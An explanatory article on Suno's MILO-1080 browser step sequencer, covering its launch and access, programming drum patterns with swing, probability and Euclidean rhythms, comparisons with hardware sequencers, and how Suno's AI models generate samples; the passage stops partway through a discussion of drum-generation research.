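# MILO-1080, Suno's step sequencer with AI-generated sounds

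## What MILO-1080 is and how it was launched

MILO-1080 is a music-making program that runs in a web browser. The AI music company Suno released it in March 2026 as a preview in Suno Labs, the part of its website for experimental projects. The program is a step sequencer, which divides a short stretch of time into equal steps, plays a sound on every step the user has switched on, and then repeats. It has 16 tracks, each with its own sound and its own row of steps. The name stands for "Model-Integrated Loop Orchestrator".

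The "model" is Suno's music-generating AI, one of three sources of sound for a track. On a track set to GEN, the user types a description and the AI generates a sound to match. CLIP takes audio from songs the user has already made with Suno, and SYN is a built-in synthesizer, which produces tones electronically from settings the user adjusts. The user chooses a source for each track, so a generated drum can play alongside a synthesized bass. The fullest account of the controls is *How to use Suno MILO-1080* (Wieduwilt, 2026), a guide on a website that also sells promotion to makers of AI tools. Its descriptions of buttons and menus are more useful than its praise for the product.

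MILO-1080 has several other panels around its step grid. MusicRadar's short hands-on review, *Suno takes another step into music production with AI step sequencer MILO-1080*, lists a window for setting each track's level, a window for arranging patterns into a song, and effects for the finished mix. Users can also load their own audio and note files. Ten stored sets of patterns, which Suno calls patches and labels A to J, hold the different parts of a piece. The Idea Generator panel can fill those patches with beats and melodies once the user picks a style and key.

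RouteNote's *Suno introduces MILO-1080 step sequencer as it expands its AI music tools* (2026) quotes Suno's description of MILO-1080, which begins "quirky, fun-first, mixed compositional, generative, procedural". The article also relays comments that Kieron Donoghue, a developer, made to the trade publication Music Ally. Donoghue said that a step sequencer is "not a tool for casual users" and that Suno was trying to attract people with some production experience by offering one. This is an outsider's inference about Suno's strategy, but a reasonable one, because a blank grid of steps gives little help to somebody who has never made a beat.

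### One bar of kick and snare

Take the plainest pop or rock beat. The music repeats in bars of four beats, and a sequencer commonly cuts each bar into 16 steps, four to a beat. The kick (the low bass drum) sounds on beats one and three. The snare, a sharper drum, answers on beats two and four. With an x for every active step, the bar looks like this:

```
Step    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16
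Kick    x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
Snare   .  .  .  .  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .  .  .
```

At 120 beats a minute, a beat lasts half a second, a step lasts an eighth of a second, and the bar lasts two seconds. The sequencer moves through the steps at that pace. Step 1 has an x in the kick's row, so the sequencer plays the kick. It plays nothing on steps 2, 3 and 4, then plays the snare on step 5. After step 16 it goes back to step 1. Raising the tempo shortens the steps without changing the pattern.

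A step sequencer needs very little logic. *Building a Step Sequencer and More*, a tutorial from Cycling '74, the company behind the music-programming environment Max, uses a single test that sends a note if the value stored for the current step is above zero. The tutorial's code sends 48 for the pitch and 127, the maximum, for how hard the note is struck, then sends a second message to end the note. A multitrack sequencer repeats the test for each row.

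The kick's row often plays a sample, a short piece of recorded or generated audio that the sequencer triggers as an instrument. A sample of one drum stroke is a one-shot, because it plays once each time a step triggers it. A loop is a longer phrase made to repeat without a gap, such as the whole two-second bar saved as audio. *What's New*, Suno's public release notes, makes the same distinction for Sounds, a separate feature that generates single samples from text. To generate a one-shot there, such as an airhorn or breaking glass, a user only types a prompt. For a loop, such as a bassline or a guitar riff, the user also sets a key and a tempo.

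The extra settings exist because a bassline has its own timing and notes, which must fit whatever else is playing, whereas a drum hit can go on any step at any speed. A loop must also run smoothly from its end back into its start, or the listener hears a click on every repeat.

MIDI, a data format from the 1980s, stores the pattern but no audio. A MIDI file of the bar above would hold four notes, two for the kick and two for the snare, with the time, length and force of each. Suno's *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026) gives the example of a part that comes out as a guitar line or a trumpet line depending on the instrument that receives it. Someone using MILO-1080 can likewise keep the same four notes and replace the generated kick with a different one.

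Most producers finish their work in a digital audio workstation (DAW), software for recording, arranging and mixing music on a timeline. TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio the new platform that mixes AI music generation* uses Pro Tools and GarageBand as familiar examples to explain Suno Studio, Suno's own browser-based DAW. A timeline covers a whole song, so it has room for a singer's full performance. A step sequencer repeats a short pattern, which makes it quick for drums and repeating basslines but clumsy for nearly everything else. Wieduwilt therefore recommends using MILO-1080 to sketch ideas and a DAW to arrange and mix them.

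### From drum machines to the browser

MILO-1080's step grid is a much older idea than its AI-generated sounds. The Japanese instrument maker Roland released the TR-808 drum machine in 1980 with a row of 16 buttons, one for each step. A musician picked a drum, pressed the buttons where it should sound, and heard the result at once. The 808 made its sounds with analog circuits, while other drum machines of the period played samples, which are recordings of real drums. Step grids that played samples became standard in hardware and software.

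Manufacturers still sell new step sequencers as hardware. Synthtopia's *Stylophone On-The-Fly Performance Sequencer Features 24 Memories, Loop Recording* (2026) describes one that costs $199, has been on sale since November and uses no AI. It plays patterns of 16, 32 or 64 steps and sends the notes to other instruments. Its selling point is that a player can change pitch, rhythm and direction while the pattern runs.

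Suno has been open about borrowing from this tradition. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar*, Henry Phipps, the product manager for Suno Studio, counted drum machines and step sequencers among the "tried and true" foundations that new music software ought to include. He said this in August 2026, five months after MILO-1080 had applied the idea. MusicRadar pointed out that even MILO-1080's less common sequencing features have precedents elsewhere. Its novelty therefore lies mainly in its AI-generated sounds and the Idea Generator.

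### The company behind it

Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg founded Suno after working at Kensho, a company that builds AI for financial data. Suno opened its web application to the public in December 2023. The product that made it known requires far less of the user than a step sequencer does. In *Make any song you can imagine*, Suno promises a complete song, with vocals, lyrics and full production, from one text prompt in under a minute. Since mid-2025, the company has also been adding tools for people who want to edit, buying the browser-based DAW WavTool and launching Suno Studio, while record labels are suing it over copyright.

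Suno was already large when MILO-1080 appeared. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that Suno had more than 2 million paid subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue (subscription income expressed as a yearly rate) as of February 2026. Investors had valued the company at $2.45 billion the previous November. By June, they valued it at $5.4 billion in the funding round announced by Shulman (2026) in *Suno raises $400M+ Series D at a $5.4B Valuation*. More than 100 million people had used Suno by September, according to the company.

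MusicRadar reports that Suno has two million active users, but that is probably its number of subscribers. The difference matters because paying subscribers and people who only have an account may not have had the same access to the MILO-1080 experiment.

### A launch without an announcement

The exact release date is uncertain. RouteNote, Wieduwilt and Music Ally, whose report RouteNote drew on, all covered MILO-1080 on 24 March 2026, so the preview was open by then and had probably not been open long. Suno's blog, where a launch post would normally appear, lists nothing between an update to Suno Studio on 6 February and a new song model, v5.5, on 26 March.

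Suno's other public pages provide no more information. Its release notes, in a version from late November 2026, cover Sounds, v5.5 and even a keyboard for text messages, but have no entry for MILO-1080. The independent *Suno Guide*, updated on 2 December 2026, also reports no mention of the tool in the release notes, the blog index or the help center, and therefore lists none of its features.

Suno's *SDC*, an undated playlist of 29 songs from a community challenge on the chat service Discord, has the words "Friends with MILO" in its full title. In some of the songs' prompts, Milo is a cheerful robot, and one prompt specifies a voice that introduces itself by that name. The playlist doesn't describe a sequencer and is hard to read as a launch announcement.

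### Who could open it, and whether it is still there

Suno charges for generated audio in credits. As of November 2026, free accounts receive 50 credits a day, and the Pro plan costs $10 a month and includes 2,500, according to the *Suno Guide*. Each song request uses ten credits and returns two versions.

Early accounts of MILO-1080 disagree about which users could open it. Wieduwilt wrote that the tool required a Pro plan and that free users could not open it. MusicRadar's reviewer opened it and tried the sequencer and the Idea Generator, but could not generate sounds because that took paid credits. The reviewer did not specify what kind of account they had.

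Most likely, anyone with an account could use the grid and the synthesizer, and only generating sounds required payment. Wieduwilt's guide is inconsistent about the rule. In one place, free users can see the Labs section but not enter the tool, and in another they cannot see Labs at all. Charging for generation would also match Suno's practice with Sounds, which requires a Pro or Premier subscription. It is also possible that both reports were correct at the time and Suno changed the rule in between. Wieduwilt warned readers that the requirements of an experimental feature might change.

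It is less clear whether Suno still offers MILO-1080 in December 2026. The release notes neither list it nor record its removal. Its absence is weak evidence of withdrawal, because Suno did not list it in March either, when people were clearly using it. Suno could have merged the sequencer into its DAW, since the rebuilt Studio 2.0 of August 2026 gained a synthesizer and MIDI editing, both of which MILO-1080 had, but the list of new features for that release does not include a step sequencer. A prospective user would have to log in and check the Labs section.

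Even if the preview is still running, its generated sounds may have changed. Suno retired all its earlier song models on 9 September 2026, when it launched the v6 family, and it has not documented which model supplies the GEN tracks. Wieduwilt's instructions for GEN describe the tool as it worked with Suno's models in March. Songs already in users' libraries were kept, so material for CLIP tracks should be unaffected. The synthesizer does not depend on a song model.

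## Programming a drum pattern by hand

A user can make a beat on MILO-1080's step grid without generating any sounds, for instance by loading drum recordings from their own computer. Wieduwilt describes the grid's controls in detail, but there is no official manual to check his description against.

### Tempo and the length of a step

The user first sets the tempo, anywhere from 40 to 300 beats per minute. Tapping a button in time with other music also works: two taps half a second apart mean 60 / 0.5 = 120 beats per minute. If four steps make a beat, each step is a sixteenth note, and its length in seconds is

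```
60 / (tempo x 4)
```

At 120 beats per minute, each step lasts 0.125 seconds and the bar lasts 2 seconds. At the slowest setting, a step lasts 0.375 seconds and the bar 6 seconds. At the fastest, the bar lasts 0.8 seconds.

Wieduwilt gives the default as "16 steps at 1/4 note timing", which is ambiguous. On most sequencers, such a fraction is the length of one step. *Korg SQ-64* (Vincent, 2021), a review of a hardware sequencer, lists 1/32, 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4 as the timing settings for each track, and Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide for iPad* also defines the step rate as a note value. On that reading, each MILO-1080 step lasts one beat, and 16 steps fill four bars, or 8 seconds at 120 beats per minute. But Wieduwilt may have meant a quarter of a beat, which is a sixteenth note, and then the 16 steps would last 2 seconds.

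The default step probably lasts a quarter of a beat rather than a full beat. If every step lasted a full beat, no drum could sound between beats, and even at 300 beats per minute the steps would be only as short as sixteenth notes at 75. Users may be able to change the step length, since it is described as a default, but Wieduwilt lists no alternatives. Anyone with access can check the default by setting the tempo to 120, switching on only step 1 and timing the gap between hits.

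### Steps and loudness

Clicking a cell in the grid switches its step on. Suppose the user starts from the plain rock bar of kick and snare. A hi-hat, a pair of cymbals that makes a short tick when closed, goes on every odd-numbered step. One extra kick on step 8 leads into the kick on step 9. With a capital X for a loud hit and a small x for a quiet one, the bar looks like this:

```
Step    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16
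Kick    X  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
Snare   .  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  X  .  .  .
Hi-hat  X  .  x  .  X  .  x  .  X  .  x  .  X  .  x  .
```

Dragging up or down on a cell sets that step's velocity, a MIDI term for how hard a player strikes a note. Sequencers mostly use it to control loudness. Eight hi-hat ticks at equal velocity sound mechanical. Making the ticks between the beats quieter gives the bar a pulse, and a quiet kick on step 8 sounds like a lead-in to the next kick. The volume fader in MILO-1080's mixer raises or lowers every hit on the track together, so it can't create these differences.

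MILO-1080 stores a velocity for each cell, so a snare and a hi-hat on the same step can differ in loudness. On Roland's T-8, the user marks steps as accents, and according to Roland's *Basic operations (basic steps for inputting notes)*, an accent applies to all the rhythm instruments at once. Accenting a snare on step 5 would therefore also accent a hi-hat on that step.

### Swing

The steps in a bar are evenly spaced when played exactly as written. Swing delays every second step, which produces the long-short rhythm of jazz and much hip-hop. Conceptual Machines' *Step Sequencer*, the manual page for another software sequencer, also defines its swing control as an offset to every other step.

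Swing delays the second step in each pair. At 120 beats per minute, two sixteenth-note steps take 0.25 seconds, split equally when there is no swing. A common strong swing setting gives the first step two thirds of that time and the second one third, so the second step starts 0.167 seconds into the pair instead of 0.125, about 42 milliseconds late. The next pair still begins on time, so the bar still lasts 2 seconds.

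In the example beat, this moves only the extra kick on step 8, from 0.875 to 0.917 seconds, closer to the kick at 1 second. Swing at the sixteenth-note level delays only even-numbered steps, and all the other hits fall on odd ones, so the hi-hat stays even. A user who hears little change when moving the slider has probably programmed a similar beat. Adding a few quiet hi-hats on even steps makes the swing audible.

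Another solution is the menu in Apple's sequencer that applies swing to eighth notes or to sixteenths. With eighth notes selected, the same two-thirds setting would move the hi-hat on step 3 from 0.25 to 0.333 seconds and delay those on steps 7, 11 and 15 by the same amount. Wieduwilt mentions only a slider for MILO-1080, without units, so users have to set it by ear.

### Probability and conditions

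Even with swing, the bar is identical on every repeat. To vary it, users can give a step a probability, the chance that it plays each time the sequencer reaches it. Hovering over a cell shows the percentage. Wieduwilt recommends lower values for hi-hats and percussion, and 100% for the main kicks and snares so the beat keeps its foundation.

Suppose the user sets the four quiet hi-hats, on steps 3, 7, 11 and 15, to 60%. On average 4 x 0.6 = 2.4 of them sound in each bar. If the program makes a separate random choice for every step, the chance of hearing all four is 0.6 x 0.6 x 0.6 x 0.6, or about 13%. The full spread is:

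| Quiet hi-hats that sound | Share of bars |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One | 15.4% |
| Two | 34.6% |
| Three | 34.6% |
| All four | 13.0% |

At 2 seconds a bar, the complete pattern plays about every 15 seconds. Bars with none of the four are much rarer, at roughly one in 39. The four settings allow 16 possible bars in total.

Random omission changes which notes play, but the remaining notes stay exactly on the grid and at their programmed loudness. Wieduwilt calls the result "humanization", but the term overstates the effect, because a drummer's unevenness lies largely in small deviations of timing and force. The Korg SQ-64 lets users imitate the timing deviations by moving individual steps up to half a step early or late. Wieduwilt describes no such control in MILO-1080.

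The cells also have what he calls "condition badges", though he doesn't list the conditions. On other sequencers, a condition is a fixed rule about when a step plays. The SQ-64, for example, has conditions called Alternation patterns, which set how often a step plays over two, three or four cycles of the pattern.

A condition can place an extra snare in every fourth bar, where listeners will come to expect it. A probability of 25% plays the snare equally often on average but at irregular intervals, with a 10% chance that eight bars will pass without it. If one step has a condition to play every third bar and another every fourth, the combined pattern takes 12 bars to repeat, or 24 seconds at 120 beats per minute. Vincent found this kind of rule useful for making a short sequence feel much longer.

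MILO-1080's FILL button adds a fill, a short burst of extra drumming that leads from one part of a song to the next. Wieduwilt does not explain where the extra notes come from. On the SQ-64, a function of the same name adds random notes between the active steps, and the user sets how often as a percentage. Vincent enjoyed it but noted that on the percussion track it fills all the drums at once.

### Euclidean rhythms

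MusicRadar also lists Euclidean sequencing among MILO-1080's features. In Euclidean sequencing, the user chooses a number of hits and a number of steps, and the sequencer spreads the hits as evenly as possible. With 4 hits over 16 steps, there is one hit every four steps. Three hits over eight steps can't be spaced equally, because 8 is not divisible by 3.

Godfried Toussaint, in *The Euclidean Algorithm Generates Traditional Musical Rhythms* (2005), took a solution from physics. An engineer named Bjorklund had needed to spread pulses evenly over time slots in the timing system of a neutron accelerator. His method starts with all the hits followed by all the rests, then keeps distributing whatever is left over. For three hits and five rests it goes like this:

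```
Start                          [x] [x] [x] [.] [.] [.] [.] [.]
Add a rest to each hit         [x .] [x .] [x .] [.] [.]
Distribute the leftover rests  [x . .] [x . .] [x .]
Join the groups                x . . x . . x .
```

The first round leaves two rests over, and the second leaves one short group. Euclid's algorithm gives the same remainders, 2 and 1, when it computes the greatest common divisor of 5 and 3 by repeated subtraction, which is why Toussaint named the rhythms after Euclid.

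The gaps between hits in this pattern are 3, 3 and 2 steps, which is a famous rhythm called the Cuban tresillo. Toussaint also finds it in West African bell playing and in the bass of Elvis Presley's "Hound Dog".

A formula gives the same family of rhythms with less work. For k hits over n steps, number the hits from i = 0 to k - 1 and place each one at

```
floor(i x n / k)
```

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For k = 3 and n = 8, the exact positions are 0, 2.67 and 5.33, so the hits fall on steps 0, 2 and 5. The formula counts from zero. On a grid that counts from one, those are steps 1, 3 and 6. sdiy.info's *Euclidean rhythm* notes that Bresenham's line algorithm, a method for drawing a sloping line on a grid of pixels, produces these rhythms as well, and the formula works on the same principle.

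The gaps are now 2, 3 and 3. This pattern is a rotation of the tresillo, whose gaps are 3, 3 and 2, because starting the tresillo on its last hit produces the same sequence. *Euclidean rhythm with palindromic rests* (2023) counts any rotation of a Euclidean rhythm as Euclidean, and *The Distance Geometry of Music* (2007) proves that Euclidean rhythms maximize evenness. Against a kick on step 1 and a snare on step 5, the two versions still sound like different rhythms because their hits fall in different places.

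For k = 5 and n = 16, the exact positions are 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6 and 12.8. Rounding down gives 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, with gaps of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Toussaint identifies this cycle with Brazilian bossa nova, which usually starts on the third hit:

```
Step         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16
5 over 16    x  .  .  x  .  .  x  .  .  x  .  .  x  .  .  .
Bossa nova   x  .  .  x  .  .  x  .  .  .  x  .  .  x  .  .
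```

The row of crosses and dots in the 2005 paper has one dot too many, so the paper's list of gaps is better for comparison.

Much of the rock bar is Euclidean too. Its original kick is 2 hits over 16 steps, its snare is the same rhythm four steps later, and its hi-hat is 8 hits over 16. The gaps in a Euclidean rhythm never differ by more than one step, so the extra kick on step 8 breaks the pattern by leaving gaps of 7, 1 and 8. Many good rhythms are uneven. The Cuban son clave begins with a tresillo, but its gaps over the full 16 steps are 3, 3, 4, 2 and 4. The Euclidean method is a quick way to make rolling, interlocking percussion, but clicking the cells is just as fast for a backbeat.

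Neither MusicRadar nor Wieduwilt describes the Euclidean control. A user who can't find it can work out the positions with the formula and click them in. A rhythm that doesn't fit a row of 16 is harder to program, such as the South African clapping pattern of 5 hits over 12 steps in Toussaint's list. Wieduwilt recommends the tool for polyrhythms, in which parts with different cycles overlap, so MILO-1080 may allow a row of 12 steps to repeat against rows of 16, but he doesn't mention a length setting for single tracks. The two rows would line up again after 48 steps, or 6 seconds at 120 beats per minute.

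### From patches to a song

A finished bar goes into one of ten patches, labeled A to J. Each patch holds step patterns for all 16 tracks, and switching between patches is instant. Wieduwilt suggests a sparse intro in patch A, a verse in B, a build-up in C, the chorus in D and a breakdown in E. For the example beat, A might contain only the hi-hat, B the full bar, and D the full bar plus quiet hi-hats on the even steps. When the loop button and auto-advance are both on, MILO-1080 plays the patches in order.

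Ten patches played once each are too short to make the full song arrangement Wieduwilt describes. Each patch is one bar of 16 sixteenth-note steps, so at 120 beats per minute all ten last 20 seconds, while a three-minute song needs 90 bars. Even if each step lasted a whole beat, the ten patches would fill only 80 seconds. A full arrangement therefore has to repeat patches. For example, four bars of A, then eight each of B, D, B and D, four of E and eight of D make 48 bars, or 96 seconds.

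According to MusicRadar, users can arrange several sequences in the Song window. That makes it the natural place to set such repeats, but the review does not explain how the window works. If it does not allow repeats, the user would have to switch patches by hand during playback or assemble the song in a DAW.

A MILO-1080 patch stores all the tracks together. This is easier to follow than the SQ-64's system but less flexible, because a verse with the same drums and a different bassline takes up a second patch. The SQ-64 stores 16 patterns for each track separately, so the drums can stay on one pattern while the bass moves to another. Vincent liked that freedom but found chaining the patterns convoluted, with too many button combinations, and warned that users could mix up their patterns by accident.

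### Comparison with other sequencers

MILO-1080's sequencing features have precedents, as MusicRadar noted. One earlier sequencer, the SQ-64, had per-step probability, conditions, fills and pattern chains when Vincent reviewed it in May 2021, almost five years before MILO-1080 appeared.

Other products offer further pattern-programming features. Roland's *Creating a pattern (step sequencer)*, from the manual for the SH-4d synthesizer, covers shuffle (another name for swing), velocity, probability and chaining. The SH-4d allows up to 64 steps per part and stores 128 patterns. Fender's manual for the DAW Studio Pro describes drum patterns with stored variations and a trigger probability for each step. The $199 Stylophone sequencer covered by Synthtopia has swing, a random step effect and eight pattern chains that the player can switch during playback.

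Euclidean rhythms are less common but easy enough to find. Synthtopia's *Midicake UNA Combines Generative Sequencing With Hands-On MIDI Control* (2026) lists "Euclidean-style muting" along with swing and probability. ADEPT, a 12-track hardware sequencer, has a dedicated Euclidean mode and step conditions, according to Synthtopia's *ADEPT Turns MIDI Sequencing Into an Interconnected Musical System* (2026). Both reports date from the autumn after MILO-1080's release, and ADEPT's maker was still raising money to produce it in November. The open-source hardware listed by sdiy.info, such as Mutable Instruments' Grids, is better evidence that the idea was in use before MILO-1080's release.

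| MILO-1080 feature | Also found in |
|---|---|
| Loudness per step | Roland SH-4d, Conceptual Machines |
| Swing | Logic Pro for iPad, Roland SH-4d, Stylophone On-The-Fly |
| Probability per step | Korg SQ-64, Roland T-8, Fender Studio Pro |
| Conditions | Korg SQ-64, ADEPT |
| Euclidean rhythms | Mutable Instruments Grids, ADEPT |
| Stored patterns and chaining | Korg SQ-64, Roland SH-4d, Stylophone On-The-Fly |

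Some rival sequencers offer more control over playback. The SQ-64 can split a step into as many as 16 rapid repeats and play a pattern backwards or at random. Apple's sequencer also has reverse and random playback. Wieduwilt mentions none of these features for MILO-1080, but a guide written so soon after the launch may omit some controls.

MILO-1080's advantage is convenience, since it needs only a browser. The SQ-64 cost $299.99 and needs other instruments to make sound. Musicians who already own a DAW with a step sequencer gain little from this convenience. MILO-1080 is also not the only sequencer that can write patterns automatically, since Conceptual Machines' sequencer can generate them with AI.

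## Making samples from prompts and from earlier songs

The grid places the rock bar's snare on steps 5 and 13 but doesn't determine its sound. In MILO-1080, the user can describe a snare for Suno's AI to generate, cut one out of a song they made earlier with Suno, or load a recording from their own computer.

The quality of the generated sounds is unclear from the reviews, because MusicRadar's reviewer could not try them and Wieduwilt recommends the feature without describing any results.

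### A snare in GEN mode

A sensible first prompt for a GEN track is "crisp hip hop snare drum", an example from Suno's help page for Sounds, its separate sample generator. The user can then switch on steps 5 and 13 to hear the snare with the kick and hi-hat.

A generated snare can have faults that a sample from a commercial pack rarely has. It may begin with a short silence. If the silence lasts 20 milliseconds, every snare lands 20 milliseconds late, about half the delay that strong swing gives an even-numbered step. The snare may also ring too long. At 120 beats per minute the two snares are a second apart, so one with two seconds of reverb is still sounding when the next begins. Wieduwilt describes no control for trimming a GEN sound. The simplest remedy is a new prompt with words such as "short" and "dry" (producers' term for "without reverb").

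In MILO-1080's note mode, moving a step up or down changes its pitch, so one generated sound can play a melody. Samplers traditionally change pitch by playing the audio faster or slower. To raise a sound by n semitones, the distance between neighboring piano keys, the sampler multiplies the speed by

```
2^(n / 12)
```

If a sampler raises pitch by playing a sound faster, going up three semitones means playing it 1.19 times as fast, which shortens a half-second sound to 0.42 seconds. Going up an octave, or 12 semitones, shortens it to 0.25 seconds. Some samplers instead stretch the audio to keep its length. Wieduwilt does not say which method MILO-1080 uses, but playing a long sound an octave higher would show whether it ends sooner.

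Wieduwilt recommends GEN mainly for unusual textures, experimental instruments and layers meant to sound unlike standard samples, though he also suggests it for drums. His main recommendation is more convincing, because free recordings of ordinary snares are easy to find and sound the same every time. A generator is more useful for an unusual snare, such as one that sounds like a slammed freezer door.

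### Sounds, the better-documented sample generator

Suno introduced Sounds on 27 January 2026, eight weeks before the first reports of MILO-1080. A subscriber opens Suno's Create page, picks Sounds from the menu in Custom mode, and describes the sound. In the advanced settings, the subscriber can choose One Shot or Loop and set a tempo and key. Suno returns two results for each prompt. Suno's *Make loops and samples from scratch with Sounds* (2026) suggests adding a generated loop to an existing Studio session, so the company intended Sounds for music production as well as sound effects.

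GEN probably uses the same system as Sounds. Both features make single samples from text, and MusicRadar says that MILO-1080's samples come from prompting Suno's AI models. But Suno has not confirmed that the two share a system, and Wieduwilt mentions only a text prompt for GEN, not fields for type, tempo or key. Advice for Sounds is therefore worth trying in GEN, but it may not work as well.

On its help page, Suno recommends short, direct prompts and familiar sound words such as "whoosh", "rumble" and "kick drum". If a sound comes out too long, the user can put a duration in the prompt. A request for "coffee shop ambiance" may produce lo-fi music instead of background noise, so Suno suggests asking for chatter and clinking cups. Suno also warns, next to its example of a bongo loop, that loops may include full musical arrangements.

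Unwanted instruments in a sample are a serious problem in a step sequencer. If the bongo loop comes with its own bass and kick, the user can't mute those parts separately, and they will clash with the other 15 tracks. The user can avoid this by using a single bongo hit and placing it on the grid by hand.

A loop's tempo is easy to check by its length. Dividing 240 by the tempo gives the length of a bar in seconds, so a one-bar loop at 120 beats per minute should last exactly 2 seconds. If Suno's result runs at 118, its bar lasts 2.034 seconds, and a sequencer that restarts the loop on every bar cuts off the last 34 milliseconds. At 122, the loop ends 33 milliseconds early and leaves a small gap. Either error can sound like a stumble on every repeat.

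A model may not follow a key setting, and checking the key takes a musical ear. A model that writes most of its music in C major will often match a request for C major by accident, so *Beyond Prompted Agreement* (2026) examines how much the instruction itself affects the key. Stable Audio 3, a text-to-audio model from Stability AI, scored 0.875 for both A major and A minor, with an interval of 0.688 to 1. LeVo2, a song generator, scored zero for F minor and no more than 0.125 for G major. The scores move in sixteenths, which suggests only about 16 clips per key, but the gap between the two models is too large for the small sample to explain. Because generators differ so much in how well they follow a requested key, a user should play a Suno loop against a known note before building a song around it.

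### How a model turns text into audio

Digital audio is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Suno's models produce 48,000 of these numbers for every second of sound, CEO Mikey Shulman said in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview recorded before the v6 models came out. A half-second snare in mono (one channel) therefore takes 24,000 numbers, and a three-minute song takes 8.64 million per channel.

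Predicting so many values one by one would need an enormous amount of computing. Shulman said Suno's founders first calculated that good music was out of reach by a couple of orders of magnitude. They then found a way to compress audio very efficiently. He described the general method in early 2024 on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. One model learns to encode sound as tokens, which are codes from a fixed set, much as a language model breaks text into pieces of words. The music model works with those tokens, and a decoder turns its output back into a sound wave.

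Shulman kept the details secret, so the saving can only be illustrated. Suppose the encoder divides audio into 50 slices a second. Each slice then stands for 960 audio values:

| Sound | Length | Audio values per channel | Slices at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snare one-shot | 0.5 seconds | 24,000 | 25 |
| One-bar loop at 120 beats per minute | 2 seconds | 96,000 | 100 |
| Song | 3 minutes | 8,640,000 | 9,000 |

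Suno's models generate the tokens by autoregression, which means producing the sound piece by piece in order. At each point the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and all the tokens so far. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. For a sequence of n tokens, the total probability is a product:

```
P(t1, t2, ..., tn | prompt)
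  = P(t1 | prompt) x P(t2 | prompt, t1) x ... x P(tn | prompt, t1 ... tn-1)
```

Suppose that, after the opening crack of a snare, a token for a dry ending has a 60% probability and a token for a ringing one has 40%. One run may pick the dry ending and another the ringing one, and the rest of the sound builds on that choice. The same prompt can therefore produce two different snares, so a user who likes a result should save the audio as well as the prompt.

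Diffusion works on the whole clip at once, refining noise into sound. In training, the developers mix recordings with random noise in varying proportions:

```
noisy clip = a x clip + b x noise,   where a² + b² = 1
```

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the recording is still recognizable, but when a is close to zero, the mixture is almost all noise. The model learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To generate a snare, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, with the prompt guiding each estimate, so the attack and the tail form together. Diffusion models for audio also commonly work on a compressed version of the sound, so compression can blur the result with either method.

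Neither method requires a list of instruments. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno deliberately left musical knowledge out of its models, because a model restricted to 200 instruments could make only those 200 sounds. Including "snare" in a MILO-1080 prompt therefore makes snare-like sounds more likely rather than selecting a stored drum, so the result may be a drum that never existed or a sound that isn't quite a snare.

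### Full songs at the cost of crisp sound

Suno chose autoregression because it wanted to make complete songs. The model can keep adding tokens for as long as the song lasts, and playback can begin before the whole song has been generated. According to Shulman, most other systems at the time stopped after 10 or 12 seconds. He accepted worse sound to get longer songs, and said that every competitor had "way crisper audio". A listener could recognize a Suno song by its poor sound within a second.

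A single drum hit needs the opposite compromise. It lasts half a second and has no verse or chorus to connect, so being able to continue for three minutes doesn't help, but crispness matters a great deal. Much of a snare's character is in its attack, the first few milliseconds after the stick lands. Five milliseconds are 240 audio values, a quarter of one slice in the example above. If compression smears them, the snare loses its snap, and the sequencer repeats that dull hit twice in every bar.

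That is a reason to expect weak drum hits from GEN, but not a strong one. Shulman was describing Suno's earlier models, and Suno promised clearer audio in its 2025 release notes for v5. The compression, rather than autoregression, may also have caused the dullness, in which case a better encoder and decoder could fix it. A short sound is also easier to generate in one respect, because an early mistake can spoil only 25 slices of a snare, compared with 9,000 of a song.

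The way Suno tunes its models may cause a different problem. Shulman said that music has no right answers to test a model against, so Suno relies heavily on data about what its users prefer. The company records signals of which of a song's two versions the user liked better, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). This favors recordings that are pleasant to hear on their own, but a producer often wants a plain, dry hit that only works alongside other sounds. Tuning for finished songs could therefore make a sample generator more likely to add reverb and accompaniment, which is consistent with the music that turns up in requests for coffee-shop noise.

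### Experiments on generated drums

Research on other systems shows that autoregression can work for making drum hits. *DOSE* (2025) describes a model that takes a full mix as input and generates the kick, snare and hi-hat as clean one-shots. It uses a separate transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, for each drum. Each transformer generates its hit token by token, as Suno's models do with songs. Separate transformers extracted the drums better than a single shared one.

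To make the training data, the researchers built drum tracks from known one-shots, mixed them at random with other instruments, and collected 360,000 pairs of a mix and the hits inside it. Because they knew which snare had gone into each mix, they could compare the generated snare with the real one. A text prompt has no single correct snare to compare against, since thousands of different snares would fit "crisp hip hop snare drum". Success in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a model turns words into drums.

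*The Inverse Drum Machine* (2025) describes a system that works out which drums play in a recording and when, and synthesizes the hits as part of separating the drums from one another. The paper reports that the system learned one-shots for nine instruments across six drum kits. The researchers compared examples, including a snare and a tom, with reference recordings and found both the attack and the sustained part realistic. That judgment rests on selected examples rather than a score, so it is weaker evidence than their measurements of the separation. It does suggest that a neural network trained specifically on drums can produce a sharp attack.

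Rhythm is easier to score. The system in *The Rhythm In Anything* (2025), called TRIA, turns a recording of someone beatboxing into drums, with a second recording to set the sound of the kit. Its creators took 250 outputs from each version of TRIA and from a rival called MelodyFlow, which takes the desired sound as text. A transcription program then found the kicks and snares in the output, and the researchers compared their timing with human annotations of the beatboxing. Their measure, the F1 score, penalizes both missing and superfluous hits:

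```
F1 = 2 x matching hits / (hits in the original + hits in the output)
```

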